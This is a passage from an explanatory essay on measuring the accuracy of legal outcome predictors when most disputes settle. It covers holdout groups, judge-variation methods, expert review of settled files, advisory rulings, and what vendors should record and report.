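This is the Priest-Klein condition for trial, rearranged and without settlement costs. Here the costs (C) and the estimates of the plaintiff's chance (P) are those for the appeal. If the costs total $20,000 and the estimates are 20 percentage points apart, only disputes worth more than $100,000 continue. The researcher can't observe this threshold, so Hylton and Kim estimate it from facts that might affect costs or disagreement, such as the number of lawyers, the length of the opinion and whether the plaintiff won at trial.

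Hylton and Kim tried the method on 136 Louisiana appeals over deaths, decided between 1901 and 1950. An ordinary regression found that the families of white victims received about $4,000 more than those of Black victims, after allowing for wages, occupation and some other factors. The corrected estimate of the gap was about $6,150. Nobody can check which figure is closer to the truth without knowing what courts would have awarded in the disputes that settled. Hylton and Kim describe the exercise as largely a "proof of concept."

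Their method can't yet recover the 82%, because it estimates the size of awards, and the 1,000 disputes record only who would win. They suggest extending it to other kinds of outcome. The method also assumes that disputes continue because both sides are too optimistic, so it would need a different selection rule when they continue because of private information.

### Holdout groups

A vendor can avoid some of these assumptions by setting up a holdout group in advance. The predictor scores a randomly chosen group of disputes, but nobody involved in them sees the forecasts, much as the Mexico City researchers withheld their calculator from some suits. The rulings in this group show how the predictor performs when its forecasts haven't affected which disputes settle.

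Suppose a vendor holds out 100 of the 1,000 disputes. If courts decide a fifth of each group when nobody sees a forecast, the vendor gets about 20 rulings. Measured accuracy should average close to 82%, but its standard error would be nearly nine percentage points, so a result of 70% or 95% wouldn't be surprising. To reduce the standard error to two points, the vendor would need about 370 rulings, which means holding out about 1,850 disputes.

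A holdout group removes the selection that the predictor causes, but not the selection that already existed, because the 80 held-out disputes that end without a ruling have no verdict to check forecasts against. If courts would decide 10% of clear disputes and 20% of even ones without any forecasts, measured accuracy would be 77% even in a very large holdout group.

#### Learning about disputes that settled

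A randomized comparison can provide information about unobserved outcomes. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge saw a risk assessment in a random subset of bail hearings. As in other bail studies, the data reveal mistaken releases but not mistaken demands for cash bail.

Because assignment was random, the two groups should contain the same share of people who would have behaved well if released without bail. If one group has ten more such people among those released without bail, it should have ten fewer among those asked for bail. The researchers could therefore estimate how the assessments changed the judge's error rate without knowing the error rate itself. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 75.5% of hearings where the judge had seen it and 70% where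 the judge had not, but the error rate did not improve significantly. The review *Man and Machine* (2026) also concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

The same reasoning works for legal forecasts. In a hypothetical example with two random groups of 1,000 disputes, courts decide 200 in the group without forecasts, and the predictor is right in 164. In the group with forecasts, they decide 80 and it is right in 56. The forecasts kept 120 disputes from reaching a ruling, and the predictor was right about 108 of these, or 90%. In the private-knowledge example, it would have been right about all 126 disputes that its forecasts kept out of court. Customers would probably find accuracy on the disputes kept out of court more useful than accuracy on the rulings that remain.

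The calculation assumes that forecasts never cause a dispute to reach a ruling and never change who would win, although earlier examples showed that they can do both. It also provides no information about the 800 disputes that would have ended without a ruling anyway.

#### Size and ethics

*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) develops the method mainly for retraining medical models. A larger holdout group makes the next model more accurate but leaves more patients without a score. For a model that predicts pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition in pregnancy, the paper estimates the best group size at 10,000 to 13,000 of about 400,000 pregnancies, or roughly 3%. Holding out 3% of 1,000 disputes, or 30, would produce about six rulings. Small legal vendors would have to hold out a much larger share or wait many years to get enough rulings.

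They also warn against using people who received a score but no treatment as a ready-made holdout group, because doing so would repeat the problem with unanswered sepsis alerts.

Withholding a useful forecast can harm someone. In *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) think withholding could be defensible for the Scottish hospital admission scores, since the danger is rarely immediate and doctors have other information. They reject it for a hospital sepsis warning, even with consent, because a missed case could quickly kill a patient. By this reasoning, withholding a forecast from an insurer with thousands of small claims is much easier to justify than withholding it from a tenant facing eviction.

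Asking for volunteers respects people's choices but creates another selection effect, because parties who are already sure of their case may be the most willing to go without a forecast. Consent is also harder to obtain in a lawsuit than in medicine, because a forecast that one side sees can affect the other. Chislett and colleagues suggest that random assignment by hospital or area may be a reasonable compromise, since everyone in one place then receives the same service.

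The ethical objection to withholding forecasts from a holdout group is weakest when a product is new and nobody knows whether it helps. If a trial later shows that clients do better with the forecasts, withholding them becomes harder to defend. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that without a holdout group, errors from retraining affect everyone who uses the model. That argument is stronger for a vendor that retrains often than for one that only wants a better accuracy figure for its advertising.

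#### Parties who use another tool

A party who can't see the vendor's forecast may buy another company's or ask a chatbot. Suppose this happens in half of the 100 held-out disputes, and the other tool has the same effect on settlement. Courts would then decide about 14 disputes instead of 20, and measured accuracy would be about 79%. The vendor would underestimate how much its own forecasts affect measured accuracy.

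Lawyers may also learn how the predictor tends to rate cases from the forecasts they see, and apply that knowledge to held-out cases. Assigning whole law firms or offices to the holdout group would reduce this, though it wouldn't stop their lawyers from using a competitor's product. The vendor can ask which other tools the parties used, but shouldn't drop the disputes in which they used one, because that would undo the random assignment.

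### Differences between decision-makers

An evaluator can sometimes use differences between decision-makers instead of running an experiment. Courts often assign bail hearings to judges more or less at random, and some judges release more defendants than others. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used this variation to compare judges with an algorithm. In one simulation, the algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people.

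*The Selective Labels Problem* describes a method called contraction. The researcher starts with the defendants a lenient judge released, since their later behavior is known, and removes those the algorithm rates riskiest until the release rate matches a stricter judge's. If the remaining defendants miss court or commit crimes less often than those the stricter judge released, the algorithm performed better than that judge.

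A legal aid office could test a predictor in the same way. Suppose it randomly assigns 1,000 claims like those in the example to each of two lawyers, and takes every accepted claim to a ruling. The first lawyer accepts 900, including 90% of each score group, and the second accepts 500. Removing the 400 claims that the predictor rated lowest from the first lawyer's 900 leaves 500, and the office loses about 106 of those. If it loses 150 of the second lawyer's 500, the predictor chose better claims than she did.

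Contraction doesn't produce an accuracy figure by itself, but the lenient lawyer's cases provide bounds. The predictor would be right in about 738 of the 900, so its accuracy on all 1,000 must lie between 73.8% and 83.8%. The method requires random assignment and a lawyer who accepts nearly every case. It can't show what would happen if the office accepted a larger share of claims than its most lenient lawyer does.

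Ordinary litigation has no equivalent of that lawyer, because most suits end without a ruling even when the judge does little to encourage settlement. Suppose one judge rules on 200 of 1,000 disputes and another, who presses the parties to settle, rules on 80, with the same results as the two random groups above. The predictor was right in 90% of the additional 120 rulings. If an evaluator assumes the same rate for the 800 disputes without a ruling, estimated accuracy across all 1,000 is 88%. That is too high because the 120 were all clear disputes, while the 800 include 160 even ones.

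A judge who affects whether a case settles may also decide who wins it, whereas a bail judge doesn't decide whether the defendant returns to court. Randomly assigned mediators would provide a cleaner comparison. Some methods from bail research may still help train legal predictors. *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024) used the near-random assignment of New York City judges to correct for missing outcomes, and its predictions became more accurate and less discriminatory.

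### Obtaining the missing outcomes

#### Expert review

The most direct remedy is to ask experts how settled disputes would have ended, much as Studdert and Mello did with malpractice claims. The evaluator draws a random sample of files that never reached a ruling, removes the forecasts and any settlement amounts, and asks experienced lawyers or retired judges which side would have won.

In the private-knowledge example, the predictor would have been right in 84% of the 926 undecided disputes. If perfect reviewers read 100 of those files, they should agree with it in about 84. Adding the 38 correct forecasts among the rulings gives

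(38 + 926 × 0.84) / 1,000 ≈ 82%

The standard error is between three and four percentage points, and a hundred files is a manageable number. This estimate is far better than the one from weighting, which was 52% on the same disputes.

If reviewers misjudge one file in ten at random, the estimate falls to about 76%. The evaluator can measure their error rate by giving them some decided cases with the ruling removed, and then correct the estimate. But if the decided cases are harder than the settled ones, this check will overstate their error rate on settled files. A greater danger is that reviewers share the predictor's mistakes. If the file doesn't mention the signed release, for example, both would wrongly expect the plaintiff to win.

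Reporting expert judgments separately from rulings is better than combining them into one score. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) does this with forecasts of neurological recovery, using standard measures where the outcome is certain and doctors' judgments where treatment decisions left it uncertain.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* proposes an approach that takes less work, which is to fill in missing outcomes where experts consistently make the same decision. For example, if nearly every lawyer rejects a certain kind of claim, an evaluator could count those claims as losses without reading the files. However, lawyers might reject winnable claims that pay too little.

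#### Mock and advisory rulings

A mock trial or an advisory ruling can test a dispute more thoroughly than a file review. Both sides argue before a retired judge or a volunteer jury, whose decision isn't binding. Some US courts have used short trials like these to encourage settlement. If a vendor obtained advisory rulings in 50 randomly chosen undecided disputes and the predictor was right in 42, its estimated accuracy across all 1,000 disputes would again be about 82%, with a standard error of about five percentage points.

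This method assumes the advisory ruling matches how a court would have ruled. Parties who have already settled have little reason to prepare well or reveal damaging evidence, and many will refuse to take part. Holding the hearing before they settle would give them more reason to try, but the advisory ruling would then affect the settlement. The method probably suits small disputes best, where a hearing takes an hour and the evidence is a few documents.

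#### Forecasting settlement

A developer can also avoid missing outcomes by forecasting settlements as well as wins and losses, as Lera and colleagues do. Forecasts for settled cases can then be scored too. This suits a client who wants to know how a dispute is likely to end, but it doesn't measure how well the predictor would do if courts decided every dispute. When the parties settle most clear disputes, a tool that always predicted "no ruling" would be right in 920 of the 1,000 disputes, or 92%, without assessing who had the better case.

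A developer can report the chance that a dispute ends in a ruling separately from the plaintiff's chance of winning if it does. If a dispute has an 80% chance of settling, a 15% chance of a win for the plaintiff and a 5% chance of a loss, the chance of a ruling is 20% and the plaintiff's chance of winning in court is 15/(15 + 5), or 75%. Developers can check the second probability only on disputes that end in a ruling, so the original selection problem remains for that part of the forecast.

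### What developers should record

Most of these methods fail if the developer hasn't kept the right records. The developer should save each forecast when the software makes it, along with the date, the model version and the information used. Otherwise, a developer could later replace an old forecast with a better one from a retrained model. Lera and colleagues follow a useful rule for tests on past cases, comparing each case only with cases resolved before it began.

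The log should also record who saw each forecast and when, because a forecast that only an insurer saw may affect settlement differently from one that both sides discussed with a mediator. It should include disputes in which nobody opened the forecast, too.

Every dispute needs a recorded outcome, even if it never became a lawsuit. The categories should separate settlements, dropped claims, defaults, rulings on motions and trials. Settlement amounts would help where the parties agree to share them. Disputes that are still open need their own category, because those that end quickly may differ from those that take longer, as the Mexico City researchers found when they built their calculator from finished suits. A vendor could take all the disputes it scored in a given month, follow them for three years, and publish the results at the end of each year.

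Developers should then report results by score band instead of publishing only one accuracy figure. For the example in which the parties settle most clear disputes, the basic report would look like this:

| Forecast chance of a plaintiff win | Disputes scored | Ended without a ruling | Decided | Plaintiff wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 400 | 380 | 20 | 18 |
| 50% | 200 | 160 | 40 | 20 |
| 10% | 400 | 380 | 20 | 2 |

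A buyer could use these 15 numbers to check calibration on the decided cases, reweight those cases to get the 82% figure, and calculate bounds under different assumptions. A full report would split the endings into more categories and give separate tables for disputes with and without a visible forecast. Small vendors with too few rulings for narrow score bands should use wider ones and still publish the counts.
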